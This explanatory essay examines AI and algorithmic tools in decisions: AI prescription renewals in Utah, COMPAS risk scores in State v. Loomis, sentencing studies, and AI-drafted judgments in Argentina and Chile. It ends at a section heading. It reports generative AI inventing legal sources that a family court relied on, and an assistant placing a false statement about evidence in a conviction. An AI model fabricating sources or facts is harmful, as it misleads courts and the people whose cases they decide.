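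It is unclear how many such patients the AI would reach. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in obtaining prescriptions, but he includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom a refill service does little to help. The service also requires an existing prescription, so it helps people who are between doctors more than those who have never had a doctor. After about three months, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits.

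The arguments for access and for safety also rest on different phases. While a doctor approves every renewal, the system saves patients an appointment. But Oskowitz hopes AI will eventually let doctors manage thousands more patients each, which is possible only if they stop checking most of its work.

### The federal question

Utah can waive only its own rules. States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that decides on prescriptions could fall under either authority. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. According to Becker's, the FDA declined to comment in January and said the issue was outside its purview. In July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives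 would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Federal drug law also has a prescription requirement, which Holland & Knight list among the limits a state cannot change. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Under that bill, Doctronic would need the FDA's permission as well as Utah's. A Senate bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

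### Who would answer for a harmful renewal

An injured patient could sue Doctronic. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service and preserves the patient's existing legal remedies. But it creates no new ones, so the patient would still have to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, in the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for such injuries.

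Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors face malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's later presentation lists updated liability terms among the improvements to the trial.

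Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's. The agreement requires the company to have sufficient financial resources but does not mention malpractice insurance. Doctronic also agreed to cover any claims against the two state offices arising from its work under the waiver.

A renewal may carry the name of a doctor employed or contracted by Doctronic, and the Division has promised not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI. The promise applies only if the doctor does nothing beyond being named as the prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who never looks at the case would therefore be protected, but would lose that protection by phoning the patient to check on a symptom. The waiver does not block a lawsuit against the doctor in either case.

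A doctor who reviews a renewal in phase one does more than put their name on the prescription, so the waiver probably does not cover that review, and the patient can identify someone who approved her prescription. In phase three, she might find only the name of a doctor who never saw her request, and a prosecutor might find no doctor who took part. The company could still pay damages, but accountability also includes explaining the decision. Doctronic has promised to log every step of the AI's reasoning for review, but the agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that would require it to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, so she might have to sue to learn why the system approved the drug.

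## Risk scores in sentencing: State v. Loomis

The risk scores that American courts consult are only advisory, whereas Doctronic's software may eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor has seen them. A judge passes the sentence and has to give reasons, which a higher court can review, so there is seldom doubt about who is accountable. Critics question whether a judge who has seen a score is still judging the individual. The leading case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin.

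Loomis had pleaded guilty before the court received his risk score, and the dispute was about his sentence. Commentators have sometimes overstated what happened in the case. *Are We Ready for Robot Judges?* (Markou, 2017) presented it as a sign that AI might already be determining guilt or innocence.

### How the score reached the judge

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation officials place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its report describes the defendant's needs, such as housing, work and drug treatment, and shows risk scores from one to ten as three bars, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The scores are based mostly on criminal history and compare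 the defendant with people whose data are similar.

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on terms that let the judge consider them in sentencing. The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high on all three risk scores. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

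The prosecutor cited the risk scores anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years in prison. At a later hearing, Horne said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

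### Three objections and the court's answers

Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He objected first that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treats the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. It said he could check the 21 answers the report listed about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong.

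Checking the answers protects a defendant against a clerical error but not against a bad formula. A defendant who finds all 21 answers correct still cannot tell how much any of them counted. The justices knew little more. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

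Abrahamson cited research in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS, whose formula is secret. If that result holds generally, a court could insist on a published formula and lose very little accuracy.

Loomis's second objection was that using the score meant judging him by statistics about other people, although Wisconsin law entitled him to an individualised sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. But it held that a judge who weighs the score along with everything else has more information for tailoring the sentence to the person. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant, and noted that the state's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such assessments in about one case in ten.

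Loomis's third objection was to the use of gender. Secrecy was a problem here too, because the parties could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court did not settle this. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. As the court pointed out, Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, the usual constitutional challenge to laws that treat men and women differently, so a future defendant could still bring one.

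### A score with warnings attached

The court upheld the sentence and set conditions for the future. A judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and on what terms. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

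- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether such scores rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers intended it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

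The limits are hard to apply because the court lets judges use a low score as a reason to spare an offender prison, yet appears to forbid them from letting a score influence whether an offender goes to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case.

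The majority also concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight in sentencing Loomis, largely because he said so and because the other factors supported the sentence. His account may be accurate, since Loomis had a long record. But Horne had seen the score before he chose the sentence, and nobody had recorded what he would have done without it.

### Kentucky's judges and bail

Evidence from other states shows how judges use scores they are free to ignore, but not whether Wisconsin's warnings work. Kentucky has used some form of algorithm in pretrial custody decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined what changed.

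The Intercept (2020) reports the main figures from Stevenson, a law professor. In the months after the change, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, over half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways". A comparison over time cannot rule out every other cause, but the pattern suggests that judges, though told to consult the tool, returned to their old habits rather than deferring to it.

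The number of people held in jail changed less. An opinion article in The Hill describes a small fall in Kentucky's detention rate that later faded. Presumably some of those released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The same article reports that detention fell dramatically in New Jersey, where scores were part of the change, and rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after courts there adopted them. Evidently the same sort of tool can have opposite effects, depending on who uses it and under what rules.

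### Virginia's judges and the young

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports a more precise test from Virginia. In July 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom its guidelines recommended jail or prison. Points depended on the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative, usually probation or a shorter jail term. Judges could ignore this recommendation.

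Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft details the researchers' methods, which included two main comparisons. One was between offenders whose scores were just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups presented nearly the same risk, but only those below the cutoff got the recommendation, so any jump in sentences at that point should be the effect of the recommendation. In the draft, offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, put the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

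The other comparison measured the tool's overall effect by taking the change in outcomes for eligible offenders after 2002 and subtracting the change over the same period for offenders the tool did not cover. Across about 64,600 cases, the researchers found no detectable fall in incarceration and no detectable gain in public safety. The draft's explanation for both this result and the jump at the cutoff is that judges seem to have become more lenient with offenders who had the tick and harsher with those who lacked it. The legislature had wanted the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, but judges apparently also treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

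Judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative. Some may have had no suitable alternative to offer. The draft cites research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk offenders where the county has services such as mental health treatment. Others distrusted the tool. In a survey the draft also cites, one Virginia judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics", and 38 per cent of the state's judges said they relied primarily on their own experience.

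Their departures followed a pattern. The appendix compares sentences for offenders with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, and allows for differences between judges. Converted from its logarithmic estimates, the gaps in sentence length are:

| Offender | Sentence compared with otherwise similar offenders |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
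| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

The first row is the clearest case of judges declining to follow the formula. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only nine. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are impulsive and many grow out of crime. Youth therefore raises the estimated risk but lowers the blame. In the draft's simulation, if judges had fully followed the tool, young offenders' chance of custody would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4 points.

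The last row is a reason to worry about leaving such decisions to judges. The gap remained when the researchers added a second risk estimate that took race into account. Judges' discretion protected young offenders, but it also seems to have worked against Black offenders, although the records may leave out other differences between the cases.

The published article concludes that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people. The effect on incarceration depends on what the tool's advice means in practice. The appendix's alternative simulations range from a 19-point fall in the incarceration rate to a 5-point rise. The rise occurs in a simulation where low-risk offenders who had faced prison went to jail for 12 months instead.

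Virginia's results also bear on Horne's assurance about Loomis. For roughly six in every hundred offenders near the cutoff, the tick decided whether they were locked up. Their judges could all have listed other reasons for the sentence, and might sincerely have said they would have passed the same one without the tick. A judge's statement after sentencing is therefore a poor test of whether a score was decisive. Courts could test this better by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score, just as hospitals could have radiologists write down a provisional reading before they see the AI's.

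A risk score can also help a judge deflect blame for a decision. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet the 2019 draft found that sentences for rape became about 24 per cent shorter after its adoption. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them a second opinion to point to if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime. That may encourage justified mercy, but it also lets judges share responsibility for their decisions with a formula that cannot be held accountable.

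### Evidence that an algorithm could do better

The results from Kentucky and Virginia do not show that judges are good at forecasting. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions in New York with an algorithm's forecasts. Bail suits this comparison because, by law, the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, not on what he deserves. According to Stevenson and Doleac's draft, the paper's simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and calculated that racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

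An earlier version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), reports similar results in national data. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. This agrees with older research on experts and formulas, which found that people combined facts inconsistently.

Such estimates are difficult because researchers can see what released defendants did but not what jailed ones would have done. Suppose an algorithm would jail 100 people whom judges released and release 100 whom they jailed. Court records show that 40 of the first group committed crimes, but the number in the second group who would have done so, *x*, is unknown. Following the algorithm would reduce the number of people who commit crimes by 40 − *x*, so it would make matters worse if *x* is above 40. The algorithm may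 predict that *x* is 15, but the true figure could be higher if the judges jailed those people for something absent from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

Differences between judges can supply part of the missing information. If cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and researchers can see how those people behave. The method does not help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail.

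Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that some of what looks like bad forecasting may be deliberate leniency towards the young, and they expect this to affect bail as well as sentencing. If judges knowingly release a risky 19-year-old because they think jail would harm him, a better forecast will not change their minds. The 24 per cent figure also depends on the algorithm's choices taking effect, but Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old practice.

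Virginia's tool predicted reoffending less well. Given one randomly chosen person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A more elaborate model that the researchers built reached only 59.1 per cent. They point out that the offenders in their sample were fairly similar and low-level, which makes ranking harder. Even so, a judge who gave such a score little weight was ignoring little useful information.

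### Judging a person by a group

Loomis's second objection is central to the complaint about depersonalised justice. COMPAS scores can look plainly unfair to the individual. Wisconsin's own corrections department explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence.

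The usual reply is that experienced judges generalise too. When Horne inferred from Loomis's record that Loomis would probably fail on probation, he relied on a belief about how people with such records behave. Nobody can predict one person's conduct without such a belief. Judges' generalisations are also unpublished and untested, and the findings from New York suggest that they are often worse than an algorithm's.

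This reply is convincing about prediction, but it does less to justify the facts on which a score depends. Loomis can try to explain to the judge why he failed on probation, because that is something he did, but being male or unmarried is not an offence and leaves him nothing to explain. Virginia removed the socioeconomic markers from its tool in 2013, and the 2019 draft found no evidence that incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending changed as a result. A state may therefore be able to drop the most objectionable facts without much effect on these outcomes.

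The reply also leaves out that a sentence expresses blame as well as managing risk. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, reports that risk tools give on average 40 per cent more weight to youth (being 18 rather than 50) than to criminal history. In one widely used tool, being under 23 counts for as much as three or more previous violent convictions. A judge who sees only a score of eight out of ten cannot tell how much of it comes from the defendant's age, and may punish him more for his youth, even though it makes him less to blame. A breakdown of the score would let the judge set age aside, but Northpointe keeps the weights secret. Wisconsin requires that judges be warned of this, but does not require Northpointe to disclose the weights.

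### Courts and legislatures since 2016

The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and other courts have done little to restrict the scores. Iowa's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Headley* (2019) that judges may consider them as pertinent information. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, dated August 2023, lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The appendix cites, among other rules, a Kansas court rule and a Vermont corrections directive, both from 2021.

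European law is more restrictive, at least as written. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in Nebraska's law on insurers, because a judge who reads the case file and then consults a score is not relying solely on the score, however much it affects the sentence.

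## A criminal conviction drafted with AI in Chubut, Argentina

Judge Horne saw a machine's score before he sentenced Loomis, but he gave his own reasons for the sentence. In Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge pasted text from an AI assistant into the reasons for a criminal conviction and left the assistant's covering message in the judgment. Two appeal courts then disagreed about whether the conviction could stand.

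A convicted person whose judge let software write the reasons may spend his appeal arguing against something the judge never thought.

### The line above part IV

According to the appeal ruling, Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), somebody broke a window of a flat in Esquel on 17 November 2023, went in and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. Nearby security cameras recorded a grey Renault Clio and a man in blue overalls and dark glasses. A police officer who watched the recordings recognised the man as Raúl Amelio Payalef. An expert then compared the images with photographs of Payalef, his clothes and a car that the police had seized. The images were too poor for a full technical comparison, but the expert found the man very similar to Payalef. Payalef said he had been working in another town that day, and called three witnesses to support him.

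His lawyer raised two objections to this evidence. He had seen no formal record of how the police copied the recordings, and the expert's report was dated five days after the announced examination date, which he said had kept him from checking the work. If the objections had succeeded, the prosecution would have lost most of its case.

On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri convicted Payalef of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He rejected both objections in part IV of the judgment. The line above part IV read, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

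The text after that line reads like an ordinary ruling. It states that the lawyer had not shown how the missing records harmed the defence, and that experts often finish a report some days after an examination. But part IV describes the video as "presented and reproduced", although the prosecutors never played it at the trial. It also describes the judge as weighing the evidence before deciding whether it was valid. Elsewhere in the judgment, Richeri had promised to use plain language so that the accused could follow and check the reasoning behind the decision.

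### The chamber asks whose reasoning it was

Payalef's appeal did not mention AI. The three appeal judges found the sentence when they read part IV to review the two pieces of evidence that the lawyer was still contesting. Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, said that without that sentence they would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI.

Richeri was allowed to use AI under the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had issued two months before the judgment. The directives let judges use AI to draft and summarise but forbid them to delegate the decision itself. A trained person must check every output, and users must keep personal data out of the tools.

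On 15 October 2025 the chamber unanimously annulled the conviction and the trial, although neither side had asked it to do so on this ground. Judge Martín Zacchino accepted that the stray sentence was not enough by itself, but he could not tell from it whether Richeri had written part IV and asked the assistant to tidy it, or had typed in the facts and let the assistant work out the answer. Richeri had not stated in the judgment which tool he used, what he asked it or what information he gave it. The assistant had also removed the citations, which might have shown where the reasoning came from. Zacchino concluded that nobody could check reasons of such uncertain origin, so the judgment lacked the reasons the law requires.

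His colleague Hernán Dal Verme added that the constitution entitles an accused person to be tried by a judge appointed under the law, and that a private company's software is not such a judge. He also asked whether the assistant had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether that had influenced its answer.

The chamber annulled the judgment because it could not rule out that Richeri had delegated the decision, though it never found that this had happened. It ordered a new trial before a different judge rather than freeing Payalef. The new judge could not impose a longer sentence, and the chamber barred the prosecutors from showing the video they had failed to play at the first trial. It also referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court, which supervises judges.

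### The high court looks only at the stated reasons

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the high court reversed the annulment. In *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge has stated and should not investigate how he reached them. Deliberation is secret, and judges consult books, precedents and colleagues without listing them. The court treated software the same way, with the judge who signs a judgment responsible for everything in it.

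Chubut's code of criminal procedure allows a court to annul a judgment only when a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The high court held that being unable to reconstruct how a judgment was written meets neither condition. It said the AI directives bind judges but that breaking them does not in itself void a judgment.

The high court sent the case back to a new panel of the chamber, which must decide the complaints Payalef's lawyer originally made. Nine months after the conviction, no appeal court had decided them. Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026), published at the end of September, reports that the case returned to the chamber but mentions no decision since.

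### What each test catches

The chamber asked whether it could trace the reasoning to the judge. The high court asked whether the stated reasons were sound and bore the judge's signature, and whether the defence had suffered real harm. Applied to some simple cases, the tests would probably give these results:

| What the judge did | Chamber's test | High court's test |
|---|---|---|
| Decided alone, had AI tidy the wording and explained this | Stands | Stands |
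| Decided alone, had AI tidy the wording, left a trace and explained nothing | Annulled | Stands |
| Let AI decide, adopted its sound reasons and left a trace | Annulled | Stands |
| Let AI decide, adopted its sound reasons and deleted the trace | Stands, because nobody notices | Stands |
| Rested an essential point on an invented source | Annulled | Annulled |

The chamber's test catches a judge who lets AI make the decision and leaves traces of it in the text. It also catches a judge who only wanted help with his prose, because the text looks the same. A judge who carefully deletes the traces avoids detection. The best argument against relying on the test is Estefanía's own remark that the chamber would never have known without the stray line.

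The high court's test prevents a good judgment from being overturned because of a copy-and-paste mistake. Diario Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar*, a commentary on the ruling, stresses the burden of a retrial: witnesses have to testify again, and the victims and the accused wait longer for an answer. The test also lets judges correct an AI's mistakes without anyone having to prove that an AI made them. Part IV's false statement about the video is an example. Payalef's lawyer complained at the appeal hearing that the prosecution had not shown the video, so the new panel can consider whether the error matters, regardless of who wrote the sentence. The high court's ruling does not mention the error.

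But a judge who adopts a machine's well-written reasons without thinking passes the high court's test. The court required human control to be real, critical and exercised before the judgment, but ruled out the inquiry that could establish whether it was. A law that reserves judging for humans, like Italy's, has the same problem of proof.

One could argue that this does no harm, because correct reasons are correct whoever wrote them, and the accused can still challenge them on appeal. Lawyers have also long suspected human judges of choosing a result first and finding the reasons later. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of whether a language model might judge better than a human.

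Zacchino's opinion contains an answer, borrowed from the Argentine jurist Fernando Díaz Cantón. The duty to write reasons also affects how a judge reaches the decision, because a judge who knows he must justify a result has to examine it more critically from the start. Most people who write have found that an argument fails once it is on paper. A judge who has an AI assistant supply fluent reasons loses that chance to discover a flaw. The assistant could presumably have written an equally respectable part IV upholding the objections. If so, the quality of the text shows that the outcome was defensible, but not that Richeri considered the other one. This matters most on questions that could reasonably go either way, such as whether missing records had harmed the defence.

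When Richeri announced the verdict in court, before issuing the written reasons, he said he considered the disputed evidence valid. He may therefore have used the assistant to justify a ruling he had already made. That is better than using it to choose the ruling, but the reasons given to the accused may still not be the judge's own.

### Invented sources and a leftover prompt

Argentine courts had already caught lawyers citing rulings that AI had made up. In Azul, in the province of Buenos Aires, an appeal court found that a judge had done the same. According to En Línea Noticias' *«Alucinaciones de la IA»*, a family court in Olavarría had refused in December 2025 to set the fees of an official who had acted in a case about a person's legal capacity. The judge relied on a passage attributed to the jurist Aída Kemelmajer de Carlucci and on a 2019 ruling from La Plata. The appeal judges asked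 the court library to find both sources, but it could not. They then telephoned the family court, whose staff could not find them either and blamed an "error of the web".

The appeal court concluded that generative AI had invented the sources. It annulled the order because the decision depended on them, and told the family court to decide again. The result would have been the same under either Chubut test, because an order based on sources that do not exist lacks proper reasons, whether AI or a clerk made them up. The finding about AI explained the error, but the court could have annulled the order without that finding.

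A case in Chile resembles Payalef's more closely. On 6 October 2026, judges of the Court of Appeals in Santiago signed a judgment that contained the prompt someone had given to an AI system. According to La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026), the instructions were to act as an appeal judge and draft the reasoning for a judgment "[rejecting/upholding]" the appeal. An agricultural company was trying to collect on a promissory note for $54,573, and the court confirmed the lower court's decision.

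The prompt resolves one of the questions that Zacchino could not answer. Someone had asked the system to compose the reasoning, not just polish it. The bracketed choice is harder to interpret. It looks like a template in which a person fills in the outcome before the software writes the reasons, but if nobody filled it in, the outcome may have been left to the system.

By 10 October the court had issued a correction and given its *relator*, the court lawyer who presents cases to the judges, 24 hours to report on the document. Chile's judiciary had no AI rules of its own. The demand for a report makes sense if the *relator* prepared the text, but the judges had signed it. Under the Chubut high court's reasoning, they would be responsible for all of it, including the instructions they evidently had not noticed.

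### Why the injured party cannot sue the judge

A patient harmed by a careless renewal by Doctronic's software can try to sue the company, but someone in the United States who loses a case because a judge relied on AI has no such claim against the judge, according to a federal ruling of 12 August 2026. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips, a litigant in Nevada, alleged that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to decide his case. American judges have absolute immunity from civil suits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, but Phillips argued that a decision delegated entirely to a machine was not a judicial act.

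Reason reproduces the central passage of Judge Gloria Navarro's decision. Navarro dismissed the suit because she found that the act was judicial: issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case pending before the judge, and nobody claimed that the events had taken place outside the judge's chambers. She did not decide whether the allegation was true, because it would not have changed the outcome.

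Phillips's argument resembles Dal Verme's point that the accused is entitled to a real judge, but accepting it in a damages suit would have weakened judicial immunity, which exists so that judges can decide cases without fearing a lawsuit from every loser. If a claim of excessive reliance on AI could defeat immunity, any loser could make that claim, and the judge would have to prove in court how she had reached her decision. Still, the ruling removes one form of accountability altogether, because even a judge who never read the case cannot be held liable for damages.

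### Appeal and discipline

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reported the decision, points out that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

An appeal can correct the result, but it works best when AI has left visible flaws in the judgment. A litigant who suspects that AI wrote a fluent and accurate judgment has little to show an appeal court, and software that claims to recognise AI-written text will not help much. Diario Judicial's *Señor Fiscal, no use ChatGPT* describes a case in Buenos Aires in which the defence accused a prosecutor of using AI to write a brief. The appeal judges called such detectors fragile and prone to error, and one of them remarked that the defence's own document had misnumbered headings that could arouse the same suspicion. They cited the Chubut high court and rejected the challenge. The decision suggests that the high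 court's approach is spreading, though it concerned a prosecutor's brief, which does not decide a case as a judgment does.

Disciplining a judge for carelessness is better than ordering a retrial, because the consequences fall on the judge and the victim and the accused are spared a second trial. According to the AI Incident Database's *Raúl Amelio Payalef*, the high court opened an ethics investigation into Richeri after the chamber's referral. He was still hearing cases in September 2026. Guajardo (2026), in *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso*, reports that he convicted a man of abusing a girl that month and attached a letter to the judgment, telling her why he had convicted the man and that the decision was not her responsibility. Few judges give a victim so much individual attention, which suggests that one pasted passage doesn't prove a judge is indifferent.

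The high court's reasoning may also make discipline harder. It held that a judge does not have to account for the materials he used or discarded, and an investigator who asks Richeri what he typed into the assistant is asking for such an account. Chubut's code treats improper delegation as serious misconduct, but an investigator would struggle to prove it without knowing what the judge asked a person or an AI system to do.

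### Disclosure and the secrecy of deliberation

Estefanía held that judges must record in the judgment any help they had from AI. The directives, as she quotes them, do not state this duty, so she inferred it from the principles of transparency and supervision. The high court held that a judgment can be valid without such a record. Magdalena Azcurra Cattaneo and Virginia Santos, a lawyer and an engineer writing in Perfil, propose that every court list the tasks for which it permits AI and record its use in each case.

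A bare note would tell the parties very little. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that administrative courts in the neighbouring province of Río Negro drafted 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings in the first half of 2026 with help from AI. A standard sentence in four rulings out of five would soon mean as little as an insurance doctor's signature on a batch of refusals. At that scale, the chamber's test could also become disruptive, because losing parties could attack thousands of rulings for a missing or incomplete note.

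A log of the judge's prompts and the system's replies would be much more informative, because it would show whether Richeri had pasted in his own draft or asked for a ruling, which the chamber needed to know. The log could not show whether he had thought about the reply, but a judgment signed a few seconds after the software produced it would be hard to defend.

The case for keeping such logs secret is strongest when the alternative is publishing them. A judge may want to test her view by asking an AI for the best argument on the other side. If the parties could read the exchange, one of them would quote her question as evidence of bias, and she might stop asking. The high court linked secrecy to judicial independence for a similar reason. It held that a judge who had to account for all the material behind a decision would be less free to decide.

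That argument is somewhat weaker when the judge uses a commercial chatbot, because the company may keep the conversation. Azcurra Cattaneo and Santos note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that professional privilege doesn't cover chats with ChatGPT, and that a judge in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations, including deleted ones. It would be odd to withhold a judge's prompts from a disciplinary body to protect secrecy when a private company already has them. The AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT as the tool Richeri used, but Estefanía wrote that nobody knew which assistant it was.

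A court could meet most of these concerns by treating the disclosure note and the prompt log separately. The judgment would state which parts AI helped to write and what it did there. The court would keep the prompts under seal on its own system, and a disciplinary body could open them if there were specific grounds for a complaint. A judge could then experiment in private but could not hide that she had handed the work over wholesale to AI. This would not catch someone who used a personal account on her phone and kept no record.

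Chubut's procedure offers a simpler check, and Dal Verme tried to use it. Because Richeri had announced his verdict aloud before issuing the written reasons, Dal Verme searched the record of that hearing for an explanation that might allow part IV to stand. He found only the statement that the evidence was valid. If Richeri had given two or three sentences on each objection, the chamber could have compared them with the assistant's text without asking him to reveal his private deliberation. A judge could still consult an AI before the hearing, but she would at least have to understand its answer well enough to explain it in front of the accused.

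## Experiments with a language model as appeal judge

The appeal judges in Chubut could not tell whether Judge Richeri or his AI assistant had decided the disputed points in Payalef's case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) of the University of Chicago Law School left the whole decision to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated war-crimes appeal that US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment, and compared the outcomes.

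### Four versions of one appeal

Spamann and Klöhn ran the earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). During a course at Harvard, they asked each judge to imagine sitting on the appeals bench of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. They chose this court because they expected the judges not to know its law. According to the online appendix, each judge had 50 minutes with a tablet that held the briefs and earlier rulings and logged which documents the judge opened.

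The defendant, the most senior officer of a national army, had supplied ammunition, fuel and training to a separate armed group in Bosnia and arranged for its officers to draw army salaries. He knew that the group was shelling and sniping at civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Both sides agreed on these facts, so the appeal concerned only the legal question of whether aiding and abetting required help "specifically directed" at the crimes. If so, he had to go free, because his help went to the group's war effort in general.

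Spamann and Klöhn varied two things. One was the precedent. Some judges received a ruling called *Šainović*, in which the tribunal had expressly said that specific direction is not required. Others received *Vasiljević*, which describes an aider as someone whose acts are specifically directed to assist a crime, but does so while explaining how aiding differs from another form of guilt. The other was the defendant:

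| | Borislav Vuković | Ante Horvat |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Yugoslav | Croatian |
| After retirement | Government adviser on Serb victims of "Albanian persecution"; party chairman | Vice-chairman of a Croatian-Bosnian reconciliation commission |
| Attitude in his brief | No expression of regret | Deep regret at all the bloodshed |

None of this affects whether sending ammunition to an army that kills civilians is a crime, so a judge who applied only the law would have treated the two men alike.

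### How judges, students and GPT-4o decided

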